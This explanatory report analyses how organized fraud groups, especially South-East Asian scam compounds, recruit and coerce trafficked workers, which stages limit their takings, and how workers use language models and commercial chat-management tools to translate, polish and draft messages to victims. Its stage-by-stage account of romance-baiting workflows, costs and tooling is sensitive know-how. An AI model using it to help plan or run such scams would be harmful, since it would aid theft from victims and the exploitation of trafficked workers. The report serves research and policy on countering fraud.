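# What limits organized fraud, and which of those limits language models remove

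## How organized fraud works, and how to tell which step limits it

Organized fraud is theft by deception in which a group divides the work among its members and suppliers. Some find and talk to potential victims, others persuade the victims to pay, and others turn the payment into money that no bank can take back. The groups range from half a dozen people in a rented apartment to companies with hundreds of staff. The largest known operations are in scam compounds, guarded sites that house fraud companies and their workers, many of whom were trafficked. Most of these compounds are in South-East Asia.

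The usual estimate of worldwide scam losses is $442 billion a year. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a coalition of companies, governments and civil society groups, published it in 2025 after surveying 46,000 people in 42 countries, 23 percent of whom had lost money to a scam in the past year. The estimate covers every kind of scam, including those run by lone offenders, and is very uncertain. The alliance's total for the previous year, in *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months*, was more than $1.03 trillion, and a real fall of that size is hard to believe. One reason for the uncertainty is that national totals are extrapolated from few victims. In the French example in the alliance's *Measuring What Matters*, which describes a stricter method for 2026, 129 of 2,410 respondents had lost money, €1,573 on average. Scaling this up to the adult population gave a national loss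 of about €4.6 billion. With so few victims, chance alone could shift the count by about 17 percent either way, and a handful of very large losses could move the average much further.

Even for the United States, estimates of scam losses in the same year differ by a factor of two. Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) relies on a survey of just over 5,100 adults. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies losses reported to the FBI by 7.1 because, as the federation's *The Scam Economy* explains, only about 14 percent of fraud victims in a 2017 survey had gone to the police. This overstates the total if people who lose large sums report more often than people who lose small ones.

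*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), puts the workforce of the scam compounds at 300,000 or more people from 66 countries. Nobody has counted them, and OHCHR cites gaps in the screening of released workers as one reason. The figure is at least plausible, because a single site in Myanmar, KK Park, held roughly 30,000 people in November 2024, according to *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026), a study of scam centres around the world. OHCHR uses the figure for the whole workforce, but Amerhauser and Goodwin use it for people whom recruiters lured and trafficked, and add that many others work in the compounds willingly.

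### From first message to spendable money

In romance-baiting, widely called "pig butchering", scammers build a friendship or romance with the victim by text over weeks, then steer the victim into a fake investment. Two interview studies together describe the course of a typical case. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them trafficked workers. Oak and Shafiq (2025), in *Hello, is this Anna?*, interviewed 26 victims.

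The case usually begins with a message that seems to have reached the wrong number, as it did for 18 of the 26 victims. The sender is a conversation worker, a low-level worker who makes first contact and builds trust. The worker writes from a social media profile that the company set up with a purchased identity, for $70 to $100. Within the first few exchanges, the worker has to learn the victim's age, job, family situation and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. This contact stage needs profiles, contact details and many hours of messaging, most of them spent on people the team will drop.

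The trust stage follows, and its main input is labour. The worker writes to the victim every day, from scripts and in a consistent persona, often that of a prosperous professional, and asks for nothing. The insiders say this lasts weeks or months. The victims report 3 to 11 months, but Oak and Shafiq found them partly through online forums about scams, where people with long and costly entanglements may be over-represented.

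Once the victim trusts the persona, the conversation worker has to hand them over to a closer, a senior worker who handles the extraction stage. (Gressel and colleagues call the three stages Hook, Line and Sinker.) The closer needs a convincing investment website, and one trafficked worker had heard that a replica cost a little over $200. Victims first deposited between $20 and $125 and saw their balance at least double. One deposited $25, saw it grow to $100 and withdrew it as a gift card, which won their trust. Victims then deposited thousands of dollars. When another victim tried to withdraw a supposed $250,000, the platform's operators demanded a separate payment of 30 percent in tax. After that, the persona usually disappears.

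The last step is cash-out, in which the company turns a victim's payment into money it can keep and spend. In the usual sequence that OHCHR describes, the payment passes through the bank accounts of money mules, people who receive and forward stolen money, knowingly or not. Launderers then exchange it for cryptocurrency, move it between wallets, and sell it through brokers who return the proceeds to ordinary banks. A fraud company can hire launderers on a guarantee marketplace, a messaging-app market that holds deposits and settles disputes between fraud organizations and their suppliers. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary by Tom Robinson, puts transactions on the largest of these markets, Huione Guarantee, at no less than $31 billion before it closed. Merchants there also sold personal data and fake websites, so most of what a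 fraud company needs has been for sale.

### Four settings

Other organizations arrange the same work differently, and some leave parts of it out.

In a scam compound, several companies rent space from managers who also supply food, lodging and protection from the local authorities. Most of the staff are conversation workers. In one division of about 300 people that Gressel and colleagues mapped, they made up 87 percent. The companies must acquire these workers, train them and keep them from leaving.

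Salaried investment-fraud call centres resemble the legal outsourcing firms they recruit from. Amerhauser and Goodwin describe such centres in Georgia, Ukraine and the Western Balkans, where employees sell fake investments by phone from ordinary offices. One company in Belgrade had registered its workers and paid their taxes. Most employees can resign, so the centres have to offer attractive wages or commissions. They also need staff who speak the victims' languages, and officials who tolerate the business. Sources in Ukraine put the price of police protection at $10,000 to $15,000 a month.

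Small crews work from houses, apartments or prison cells. In Nigeria a "chairman" typically pays the rent, feeds the members and keeps 60 to 70 percent of what they bring in. Each member largely works alone on his own victims, but collecting the money is a separate job. Members of one Nigerian group relied on a "picker" who could accept payment in whatever form the victim chose. Some crews belong to much larger networks.

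Groups in these three settings make their money mainly from authorized payment fraud, in which they deceive the victim into making the payment. Account-takeover groups instead move money out of the victim's account without permission. *Organized Financial Cybercrime*, a 2019 review by Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues that draws heavily on police investigations in Europe and the United States, describes a fairly stable core of offenders, a layer of specialists who supply malware or inside help at banks, and money mules at the bottom. Such a group needs the victim's credentials, which it can get with malware or by phishing (sending messages that trick people into revealing them). It doesn't need to befriend the victim for months, so its conversation costs are small.

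### What it means for a step to bind

Leukfeldt and colleagues write of "logistical bottlenecks" in criminal business. To compare them, one has to express the capacity of every stage in the same unit, completed frauds per month. Suppose that 60 conversation workers each need two months of work for every fraud that succeeds, including the time they lose on people who never pay. Their capacity is then 30 frauds a month. After the same conversion for the other stages,

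*F* = min(*L*, *C*, *K*, *R*)

where *F* is the number of frauds completed per month, and *L*, *C*, *K* and *R* are the numbers that the available leads (people worth pursuing), conversation workers, closers and receiving accounts could each support. The stage with the smallest capacity is the binding constraint: relieving it raises total takings, and relieving another stage does not.

In an invented organization, leads support 50 frauds a month, conversation workers 30, closers 40 and receiving accounts 35.

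| Capacity in completed frauds per month | At the start | Conversation capacity doubled | Accounts then raised to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Conversation workers | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Closers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Receiving accounts | 35 | 35 | 45 |
| **Frauds completed** | **30** | **35** | **40** |

Doubling conversation capacity raises output only from 30 to 35, a gain of one sixth, because the organization then runs out of accounts. Conversation workers now have slack, meaning unused capacity at a step that does not limit output, so the managers would do better to look for mules. If they find enough, closers become the limit at 40.

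The shadow price of a scarce input is the extra money an organization would take in with one more unit of it. If each fraud in the example brings in $20,000, one more conversation worker, who adds half a fraud a month, is at first worth $10,000 a month, while one more closer is worth nothing. After the doubling, the shadow price of a conversation worker also drops to zero, however skilled, and room in the receiving accounts for one more fraud is worth $20,000.

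In practice, the limit is often a rising cost rather than a hard cap. An organization that has used up its regular mules can usually find others by offering a larger commission or accepting less reliable people. If the accounts for each fraud beyond the 35th cost an extra $5,000, the organization will pay, since it still keeps most of the $20,000. It will complete 40 frauds and earn less on each of the last five. The limit begins to work like a cap only as the extra cost approaches $20,000.

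The formula also ignores the size of each fraud, so it does not reflect a change that doubles what each victim pays but leaves the number of frauds the same. It treats the capacities as separate, although one improvement can increase two of them. For example, workers who persuade a larger share of the people they talk to need fewer hours and fewer leads for each completed fraud.

### Four tests for a binding constraint

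Outsiders cannot measure these capacities from an organization's books. Economists who study poor countries have a similar difficulty, because many things are wrong at once and only some of them hold growth back. They use a method called growth diagnostics to work out which ones do. Rodrik, who developed it with Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco, wants development economists to diagnose each case and choose a remedy that suits it. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) systematized the method in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, and Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, use four principles of "differential diagnosis" to assess whether a country lacks skills. Three of these principles also apply to fraud, as tests of price, workarounds and response. The other, that those who need the least of the scarce input should thrive, is of little use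 here because nobody records the fraud organizations that fail. A test of stockpiles, taken from factory management, can replace it. Any of these four tests can mislead, so the case for calling a step binding is strong only when several of them agree.

The price test is to look for an input that commands a high price or a large share of the takings. Raw contact details are not scarce by this measure, since Amerhauser and Goodwin report 100,000 German phone numbers on sale for as little as €5. Shares of the takings are harder to interpret because they also reflect power and the risk of arrest. In the fraud groups that Amerhauser and Goodwin describe in Colombian prisons, the office chief takes about half of the profit and the inmate who makes the calls takes a tenth. The chief can demand that much because he controls the prison, and a second chief would add nothing to the takings. Coercion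 also lowers pay. Some Nigerian fraudsters keep up to 40 percent of what they steal, while trafficked workers in the compounds can do comparable work and sink further into debt, so a low wage in a compound does not prove that labour is plentiful.

In a factory, unfinished goods pile up in front of the slowest machine, and the stockpile test applies the same idea to fraud. A queue of trusting victims waiting for a closer would suggest that closers are scarce, just as a surplus of stolen passwords suggests that account-takeover groups lack something they need at a later step. The test can mislead because lists of phone numbers or passwords are so easy to copy and store that they accumulate whether or not anyone could make money from them.

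A fraud organization's spending on workarounds can also show what it is short of. Leukfeldt and colleagues describe phishing groups that recruit bank employees to raise withdrawal limits, so that the same sum needs fewer mule accounts. The groups probably wouldn't take on the cost and risk of an insider if accounts were abundant. But fraud organizations also buy new tools for other reasons, such as lower costs or less exposure to the police, and a successful workaround ends the shortage it was meant to relieve. A workaround may therefore be evidence of a past shortage rather than a current one.

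The most direct evidence comes from the response test, which checks whether takings change when something tightens or relaxes the suspected limit. Only a rise after relaxing shows that the step was the binding constraint, because tightening can reduce takings even at a step that had spare capacity. In the invented example, conversation workers limit output to 30 while account capacity is 35. If police cut account capacity to 20, output falls to 20, even though accounts were not the constraint before the cut.

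A raid on a compound also removes workers, premises and equipment together, so its effect is hard to attribute to any one of them. If takings do not fall afterwards, the company may have quickly replaced what it lost rather than had spare capacity. Some 7,000 people left compounds on the Thailand–Myanmar border in little more than two weeks in February 2025, and OHCHR cites observers who say that new recruits soon fill the empty places after such operations. In romance-baiting, takings may also take months to fall. If the trust stage lasts from 3 to 11 months, as it did for the victims Oak and Shafiq interviewed, a company that loses half its conversation workers in March may go on collecting from earlier victims until the following winter.

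## How fraud organizations recruit, coerce and manage workers

Scam compounds depend on workers to chat with victims, and most of the survivors who have described the work never applied for it. Amnesty International's *I Was Someone Else's Property* (2025) draws on interviews with 58 survivors of compounds in Cambodia, only two of whom knew beforehand that they would be running scams. OHCHR interviewed 19 survivors of compounds in South-East Asia and the United Arab Emirates. Both groups probably leave out people who stayed by choice or made good money, so the interviews are better evidence of how coercion works than of what share of workers are coerced.

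### How a compound gets its workers

In 2022 an Ethiopian woman answered an advertisement for office work in Thailand, Laos and Myanmar. The recruiters offered $1,200 to $1,500 a month plus bonuses, a flight, a room and four meals a day, and asked for good English or Chinese and fast typing. She ended up in a Cambodian compound. Other survivors in Amnesty's study had expected to work as engineers, restaurant staff or casino administrators. Experts told OHCHR that recruiters now advertise salaries that are normal for the job, because unusually high ones make people suspicious. Some recruiters also hold interviews. One man had two, one at an office in Kuala Lumpur, and a Sri Lankan survivor had to send videos of his typing and his spoken English. The interviews and tests made the offers look genuine and may also have helped the companies choose among applicants.

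Personal contacts mattered more than cold advertisements in OHCHR's sample of 19 survivors. Seven were recruited by someone they knew and trusted, and another seven first heard of the job from such a person, who did not always know the offer was false. OHCHR also cites a separate study of 62 survivors, 79 percent of whom found their jobs through acquaintances.

Captives also recruit new workers. One Vietnamese worker heard that he could earn $300 to $500 for each person he brought in, and another survivor remembered managers announcing rewards of up to $2,000 at morning assemblies. A third had to find two people to replace him before he could leave.

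Recruiters usually pay for the journey. They brought 48 of Amnesty's 58 survivors into Cambodia through unofficial crossings, often at night and through jungle or across rivers. The survivors knew they had entered illegally, which gave them a reason to fear the police. Managers then charge the cost of the journey to the worker. A 19-year-old Chinese man travelled for days by boat and car through Vietnam to Bavet, a Cambodian border town. There he was told that the compound had paid $4,500 for him and that he now owed the manager this sum. Managers have a motive to exaggerate the price, since it becomes the worker's debt.

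### Debt, scripts and quotas

Most of the survivors OHCHR interviewed had their passports taken on arrival, often on the pretext that the company needed them for a visa. Several also had their phones taken. They saw a contract only afterward. A man from Bangladesh had to sign an 18-month contract that required him to make $200,000 in profit for the company and to accept heavy punishments for breaking its rules.

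The debt tends to grow from there. Managers punish workers for yawning, talking or crossing their legs at the desk, and many survivors described points systems that cut their pay for minor infractions. Medical care is expensive, and a single painkiller can cost $50. One insider told Gressel and colleagues that the company had billed him for "breathing seaside air". At least 50 of Amnesty's 58 survivors received no pay. Most of those OHCHR interviewed received something, but never the full salary recruiters had promised. The two samples cover different countries and compounds, which may explain the difference.

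New workers then learn the job from scripts. Gressel and colleagues found that standard training and playbooks let companies quickly put people with no experience to work. A Malaysian survivor described copying and pasting ready-made dialogue and taking lessons on personality types and on giving the target "emotional value". For *Fake it till you make it* (2026), Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer collected 42 scam manuals from public Telegram channels and analysed 26 of them. They matched the manuals' tactics to seven theories from psychology and communication research. One is social penetration theory, which holds that people grow close by telling each other increasingly personal things. A worker who follows such a manual shares invented secrets in a planned order and doesn't need to know the theory or be good at building intimacy. The manuals are evidence of what trainers want, but workers may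 follow them loosely.

Bosses supervise workers closely. An enslaved worker in the Golden Triangle, a zone in Laos with many scam compounds, spent months passing internal documents to Andy Greenberg, a reporter for *WIRED*, which published them in 2026. Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound*, a prize citation, lists dozens of scam guides and scripts, and enough detail about the bosses for *WIRED* to draw an organization chart. The largest item was 100 minutes of screen recordings of the compound's WhatsApp groups, which *WIRED* turned into 4,000 pages of chat logs. Workers and bosses wrote these messages minute by minute as they worked, so the logs don't depend on a survivor's memory, as interviews do. But they come from a single operation and contain only what one worker could reach. VOD's *White hat hacker infiltrates Cambodian scam operations*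 describes an earlier leak of about 14,000 Telegram messages from roughly a month inside Cambodian operations. The messages cover runaway workers, fake investment documents and the desperation of people who had lost money.

OHCHR reports that survivors worked more than 16 hours a day and sometimes 19, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Laos* reports days of up to 17 hours in the Golden Triangle. Managers also set deadlines. In Kinetz's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), a man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar said he had four days to win each victim's love, with many victims to work on. The trust stage usually lasts weeks or months, so the deadline may have been for a first sign of attachment rather than a deposit.

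Quotas vary too much to indicate how much workers actually bring in. The Bangladeshi man's contract works out to about $365 a day, while a Thai survivor told OHCHR of a target of $9,500 a day, although that figure may have applied to a team. Almost nobody could meet the higher target for long, but it may still have helped managers, since OHCHR found that workers who miss their quotas fall further into debt.

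Workers also risk violence. In one Cambodian compound, managers gave workers who missed their targets a three-second electric shock. In another, managers ordered a captive from Taiwan to give the shocks. A Sri Lankan survivor told OHCHR that managers held people in water containers for hours if they missed the monthly target. Of the 58 survivors Amnesty interviewed, 22 said they had themselves suffered torture or other ill-treatment, nearly always from managers or bosses. Punishment often took place in front of other workers.

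A company that no longer wants a worker can sell him to another compound or let him buy his way out. Of the 58 survivors in Amnesty's study, 32 had been sold, seen someone sold or heard managers threaten a sale. Managers asked a Thai boy for 100,000 baht (about $2,900) to leave, and OHCHR records exit fees of $3,000 and $4,500. For two of the men Amnesty interviewed, the demands were $25,000 and $30,000. OHCHR also cites reports of ransoms of up to $100,000, which traffickers extract by torturing the worker while relatives watch on a video call.

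### Who does what in one division

The best evidence on how a fraud company divides its labour comes from 145 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed between 2022 and 2025. They included 115 low-level scammers and 30 people in higher positions, such as team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and for safety took notes instead of recording. Two researchers separately sorted a shared part of the interviews into themes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This shows that they interpreted the notes similarly, but people who reached a charity may still differ from those who did not.

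The researchers mapped a division in Myanmar where some 260 of about 300 staff (87 percent) were conversation workers. They based the map on insiders' accounts, including floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and on staffing data that human resources staff confirmed. The other 40 or so staff (13 percent) closed victims, set strategy, laundered money and ran the technical systems.

The map shows that conversation can take up most of the labour in a romance-baiting operation, and that one company had separated this work cleanly from the rest. Gressel and colleagues also apply the 87 percent figure to scam labour in general, but a single division is too little evidence for that. The map doesn't separate closers from launderers or technicians, so the ratio of conversation workers to closers, which would matter most for judging where victims accumulate, can't be calculated from it. The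 map presumably also excludes the guards and suppliers who serve the whole compound. Some survivors told Amnesty of hundreds of guards, so conversation workers must make up less than 87 percent of everyone on a site.

More importantly, a headcount cannot show which stage limits takings. A stage that needs many hours per fraud will employ many people whether or not it is the limit. If this division had been short of accounts to receive victims' money, many of its 260 conversation workers would have been building relationships it could not turn into money, and the map would have looked the same. A headcount also leaves out cost, and forty people with scarce skills could cost a company more than 260 captives.

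### Workers who can leave

Other fraud organizations get much the same work done as the compounds without locking anyone in. *Scam Empire*, an investigation that the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project and its media partners published in 2025, used leaked files from two networks of investment-fraud call centres. One operated in Georgia and the other in Israel and several European countries. Both recruited salespeople based on the languages they spoke and paid them a salary, with bonuses for the money they brought in. One group of employees obtained a small first deposit, and another, called retention agents in the industry, then pressed the victim for larger sums.

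A bonus partly replaces the quota used in a compound, since an employee who brings in nothing earns less. The centre has to outbid the city's other employers for fluent speakers of German or English, but it saves on guards, walls, smugglers and brokers. Its staff already have the languages and telephone manner the job requires, and in their own country they attract less attention than several hundred confined foreigners would.

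West African groups recruit novices by offering to train them. In Nigeria and Ghana, novices join houses, often called hustle kingdoms, where an experienced fraudster teaches them and takes a share of what they make. A Nigerian chairman who keeps 60 to 70 percent runs a similar arrangement. The novice gets food, a bed, equipment and training, and repays the chairman from later takings. The chairman may take such a large share partly because he bears the cost of novices who never succeed, and because members can leave to work for themselves once they have learned enough.

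Pay can also replace force inside the compound industry. One man in Amnesty's study got out of a Cambodian compound in 2023, then chose to work in another because he needed money and could find no work at home. For some months he earned money there and was free to leave, but then his boss sold him to a compound that confined him. His case suggests that companies in the same business and country use both pay and force, and that a worker who accepts a wage has no protection if his boss later decides to sell him.

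### What the use of force reveals

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's theoretical study of slavery, serfdom and similar systems, shows why a shortage of workers isn't necessarily the reason compounds use force.

In their model, a worker chooses how hard to work. Let *a* be both his effort and the probability that he succeeds, and let *c*(*a*) be his disutility from that effort. A success is worth *v* to the employer, who pays a wage *w* after a success and inflicts a punishment *p* after a failure. The worker's best alternative is worth *u* to him, but the employer can reduce that value to *u* − *g* by spending on force. In a compound, *g* would represent guards, walls and the confiscation of passports.

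The employer has to satisfy two conditions. First, the gap between being paid and being punished must be large enough to make the worker choose effort *a*:

*w* + *p* = *c*′(*a*)

where *c*′(*a*) is the cost to the worker of a little more effort. Second, the worker's expected reward, after punishment and effort, must match what he could get by leaving:

*aw* − (1 − *a*)*p* − *c*(*a*) = *u* − *g*

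Eliminating *p* gives the wage:

*w* = (1 − *a*)*c*′(*a*) + *c*(*a*) + *u* − *g*

Each extra unit of force therefore reduces the wage by one unit. Since the employer pays the wage only after a success, the expected saving is *a*, the probability of success. Force is worth most to employers whose workers succeed often. It also makes each success cheaper, which leads the employer to demand more effort. Once force has driven the wage to zero, more force saves nothing, and only punishment makes people work. This case probably comes closest to describing the 50 survivors in Amnesty's study who received no pay.

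Labour scarcity then has two opposite effects. With fewer workers, total output falls and each unit sells for more, so *v* rises and employers want more effort and more force. But other employers also compete harder for the remaining workers. That raises *u* and the wage for each success, so the employer asks for less effort and gains less from force. The outcome depends on whether *v* or *u* rises more. After the Black Death made labour scarce, serfdom declined in much of western Europe and later grew harsher in the east, a difference historians have long tried to explain.

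Under this model, force would be profitable in the compounds largely because it costs little there. A foreigner who has no passport and believes the police will arrest him has very poor alternatives to staying, even if employers at home are hiring. OHCHR reports that officials have warned compound operators of coming raids, and such warnings also lower the cost of confinement. Under these conditions a company may gain from coercing workers even when it could easily find more of them. In Tbilisi or Belgrade, where employees can go home in the evening, confinement would be expensive and conspicuous, and call centres pay their workers instead. This comparison fits the model but can't prove it, because the call centres also need a different kind of worker, one who can sell by telephone in the victim's language.

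The model leaves out some things that matter in compounds. Its workers know the terms when they accept them, whereas recruiters for the compounds lie. It also assumes that employers lose nothing by punishing workers, but punishment can stop people from working. When managers found that one Chinese man had asked relatives for help, they beat him and tied him to a bed for 20 days.

### Five things that could be in short supply

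A company with a "labour shortage" may lack workers, languages, skill, effort or a place where its staff can work safe from raids. Adding workers eases only the first of these shortages, so the tests of price, stockpiles and workarounds are worth applying to each one separately.

Workers seem cheap to buy compared with what companies expect them to bring in. The compound in Bavet said it had paid $4,500 for a worker, while another company demanded that a worker bring in $200,000 in 18 months. Even a tenth of that, about $1,100 a month, would cover the $4,500 in roughly four months, before food and lodging. Exit fees also suggest that workers are cheap, because a company that lets someone go for $3,000 or $4,500 probably expects to replace him for about that much, although it may give the lower prices to workers who earn it little. The much higher ransoms reflect what a frightened family can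 raise, so they are almost no guide to the value of the worker's labour.

There are also signs that some compounds had more workers than they needed. Traffickers brought a 15-year-old Chinese girl to one compound, which refused to take her, so they sold her to another. Amnesty suspects that the traffickers had no agreement with the first compound, but a company desperate for staff would be unlikely to have turned her away. At another site, a man seemed confused when a 16-year-old boy arrived. The boy could not type, so the manager gave him two weeks to learn and had him deliver food in the meantime.

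Companies offer rewards of up to $2,000 for a new recruit, and OHCHR mentions cases of abduction, so companies still have to spend money and take risks to find workers. Recruiters have also extended their search to people fleeing the conflict in Myanmar and, according to one expert, to people who "don't even know how to use a phone." They may have run short of better candidates, or the scripts may have made better candidates unnecessary. Jay Kritiya, who coordinates a network of groups that help trafficking victims, told Fortune (2025) that "they can get more victims" unless the police arrest the bosses. In June 2026, over a year after the mass releases, compounds near Myanmar's border with Thailand still held more than 5,300 people, according to a rights group cited in Reuters' *Over 5,000 people trapped in Myanmar scam centres near Thai border* (2026). Some of them may never have left,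 so the number doesn't measure how fast companies recruit. The evidence suggests that recruiting a worker has a moderate cost, which rises when a company wants many at once, and that there is no firm limit on how many it can recruit.

Language skills were probably scarcer than workers, at least until recently. Recruiters' typing and English tests suggest this, as do early reports of a search for educated people who spoke several languages. Neither OHCHR nor Amnesty reports whether compounds paid more for speakers of some languages than others, which would be the best evidence. The clearest evidence available comes from the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onward, who routinely used language models to translate. Companies with enough speakers of every language would have had less reason to do this. If the models translate well enough, the shortage may already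 have ended for fraud by text. It is more likely to persist in call centres, where employees have to persuade people by voice in real time. Call centres still hire by language and pay for language skills.

Whether skill is scarce depends on the job. Anyone can find manuals on a public Telegram channel, and some companies get around the shortage of natural persuaders by training complete beginners. But all 145 insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior closers take over for the extraction stage, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. This suggests that good closers are hard to find. However, the study has no figures for their pay and does not report that victims have to wait for one, so neither the price test nor the stockpile test can confirm a shortage.

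Coercion can fill some skilled posts. FlowingData's *Tracking operations in an online scam labor camp* summarizes the case of Neo Lu, whose captors made him their accountant. For months he tracked millions of dollars of income and managed the camp's daily expenses. He also sent hundreds of pages of financial records and photographs to *The New York Times*. The worker who leaked the WhatsApp groups to *WIRED* did so from an ordinary position. A captive in a trusted post knows enough to harm the company and has strong reason to do it. The price of a trafficked worker does not include this risk, and the risk may be one reason why companies leave the extraction stage and the laundering to senior staff.

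Fraud organizations seem to be constantly short of effort from their workers. Deceived, unpaid workers have no reason of their own to write another hundred messages, so compounds spend heavily on team leaders, surveillance and guards to make them do it. Spending is easier to read as a sign of this shortage in organizations that do not confine people. Nigerian chairmen leave each member a share of what he brings in, and call centres pay bonuses on top of wages. Part of this money goes to getting people to join, but a flat wage could do that alone. Organizations link pay to results to get more effort.

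Results are a poor measure of effort, though. In the invented organization above, a conversation worker completes one fraud every two months on average. If the successes come at random, a worker who tries hard all month still has about a 61 percent chance of completing none. A manager who punished everyone with an empty month would punish most of the diligent workers and teach them that effort does little to protect them. This may be why bosses follow the conversations so closely in the *WIRED* logs, and why they demand so many hours, which they can observe directly. More effort may not raise takings by much. Someone in the sixteenth hour of a shift is unlikely to be persuasive, and extra messages bring in money only if the company has enough good leads and enough closers.

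A safe place to work is the hardest input to price, because it comes bundled with rent, power and protection from the authorities. Losing one does limit output for short periods. After police visited a compound in the Cambodian city of Sihanoukville in early 2022, its bosses moved workers to a building about 200 metres away. Two of them told Amnesty that they ran no scams there and were confined until the bosses sold them. The company still had trained workers during that time, but nowhere to use them. Operators also go to some trouble to keep their sites usable or to find new ones. A Malaysian man crossed more than 50 kilometres of open sea by private boat at night, on the way from one Cambodian compound to another. After authorities cut power and internet access to compounds in Myanmar, operators allegedly turned to Starlink satellite receivers.

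Over longer periods, safe places seem easier to find. Amnesty identified 53 compounds in Cambodia and another 45 suspicious sites, and Gressel and colleagues list more than 500 suspected sites in four countries. Many of these sites exist only because the workers are captive. A company that confines its staff needs walls, guards and officials who ignore them, while a crew of willing fraudsters can work from a rented apartment. Coercion therefore causes part of the shortage of safe places, and the shortage would affect a company less if it needed fewer captives.

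## What language models already do in fraud conversations

Gressel and colleagues report that language models, programs that write and translate text on request, became the main writing tool in South-East Asia's scam compounds in 2024. From late that year into 2025, they interviewed 34 insiders about artificial intelligence, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, daily. Several of them may have worked for the same companies, so this doesn't prove that every company used it, but it is unlikely to have been rare.

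The researchers called a practice routine if at least 75 percent of the 34 insiders described it (26 or more) and emerging if fewer than 35 percent did (11 at most). Translating messages, polishing their tone and drafting replies were routine. Some companies were also trying out models to vary the opening message or help one worker answer several victims at once, but these practices were still emerging. No insider described a company that had automated the whole trust stage, let alone a whole fraud. The main reason insiders gave was that trafficked workers still cost less.

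### Translation, tone and replies

Translation is the use with the most evidence. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues about messages to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. One worker who spoke no English preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. OpenAI has found the same use in the text its users submit. *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a network of accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that mainly translated running chats from Chinese into Japanese or English and the victims' answers back into Chinese. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a group that posed as lawyers and offered to recover money people had already lost to fraud, and its most common request was also for translation. Insiders may misremember, and OpenAI learns only about the accounts it catches, but both kinds of evidence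 point to translation despite their different weaknesses.

To polish a message, a language model rewrites a rough draft or a stiff translation in a chosen voice. Insiders mentioned the voice of an "upper-class professional", and the romance-baiting network asked for replies in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. The network's workers sometimes gave the model her education, job and hobbies, and usually mentioned that she dabbled in online investment.

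Drafting replies changes the worker's job more than translation does. The worker pastes the victim's latest messages, or the whole chat, into a language model and gets back a reply that fits the conversation. The reply can include a question about a sick mother the victim mentioned earlier, a detail that the writer of a printed script would have to anticipate. The worker still has to paste the text, read the reply and send it, so each conversation takes some of a person's time.

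Scammers can do all of this without special access to a model. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who worked in KK Park, said many workers there used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans. Reuters, which reported his account in *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025), could not verify every detail, but a Kenyan anti-trafficking group confirmed his rescue, and the outline matched what about a dozen other forced labourers had told Reuters.

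Companies have automated the opening message more than the later conversation. "We used bots to send greetings," one insider told Gressel and colleagues, and people took over when a recipient answered. These bots don't need a language model, since they can send everyone the same line. A model can write a different version for each recipient, which presumably makes the messages harder for platforms and recipients to recognize.

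Fluent messages often fail. Some targets of the romance-baiting network told the sender that they had spotted a scam, others asked to be left alone, and some of the network's public posts drew no response. OpenAI can see such failures because workers paste the targets' replies into ChatGPT for translation, but it cannot see whether the payments mentioned in the more successful chats took place.

### Software built for managing victims

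Copying text between a chat and ChatGPT takes a worker time at every message, and several commercial products remove that step. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) examines two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used. Di Girolamo wrote it for C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that studies conflict and security.

One of them, KT Smart Translation, lets a user log in to accounts on 14 messaging and social media platforms and chat in more than 100 languages. It stores the conversations, and a supervisor can read them in Chinese. It also includes a roleplay chatbot built on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The user gives the chatbot facts about a profession, which it retains and uses to suggest replies, so a worker with little schooling can pose as a specialist.

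The other set, sold under the name 007TG, included a program that brought messages from 15 platforms onto one screen and generated automatic replies. According to a job advertisement for an engineer to build it, the program was also meant to show whether a colleague had already contacted the same person. Its sellers promised automatic transfers of targets between users, which would suit a company whose conversation workers hand victims to closers.

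007TG also sold tools for monitoring staff. One took random screenshots of employees' computers and compiled reports on their behaviour. Another tracked emotional shifts in the targets' replies, which could help managers judge who is working hard. Completed frauds are too rare to show this, but a victim growing warmer is a sign of progress weeks before any money arrives. It is not known whether managers relied on this tool.

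Di Girolamo inspected the code of some of these products but had to rely on marketing and the job advertisement for others, so some features may have worked less well than advertised. The products also have lawful uses. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, links 007TG to at least four scam networks that took in $75 million or more, but nobody knows how much of that money the software helped them take. 007TG closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers.

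Other suppliers remained, and in August 2026 Eric Huber, who investigates fraud for TD Bank, demonstrated similar products at Black Hat, a security conference. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes one product that generates replies from a victim's profile and an invented persona, and another that sets each worker's daily number of contacts. Huber stressed that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate the fraud.

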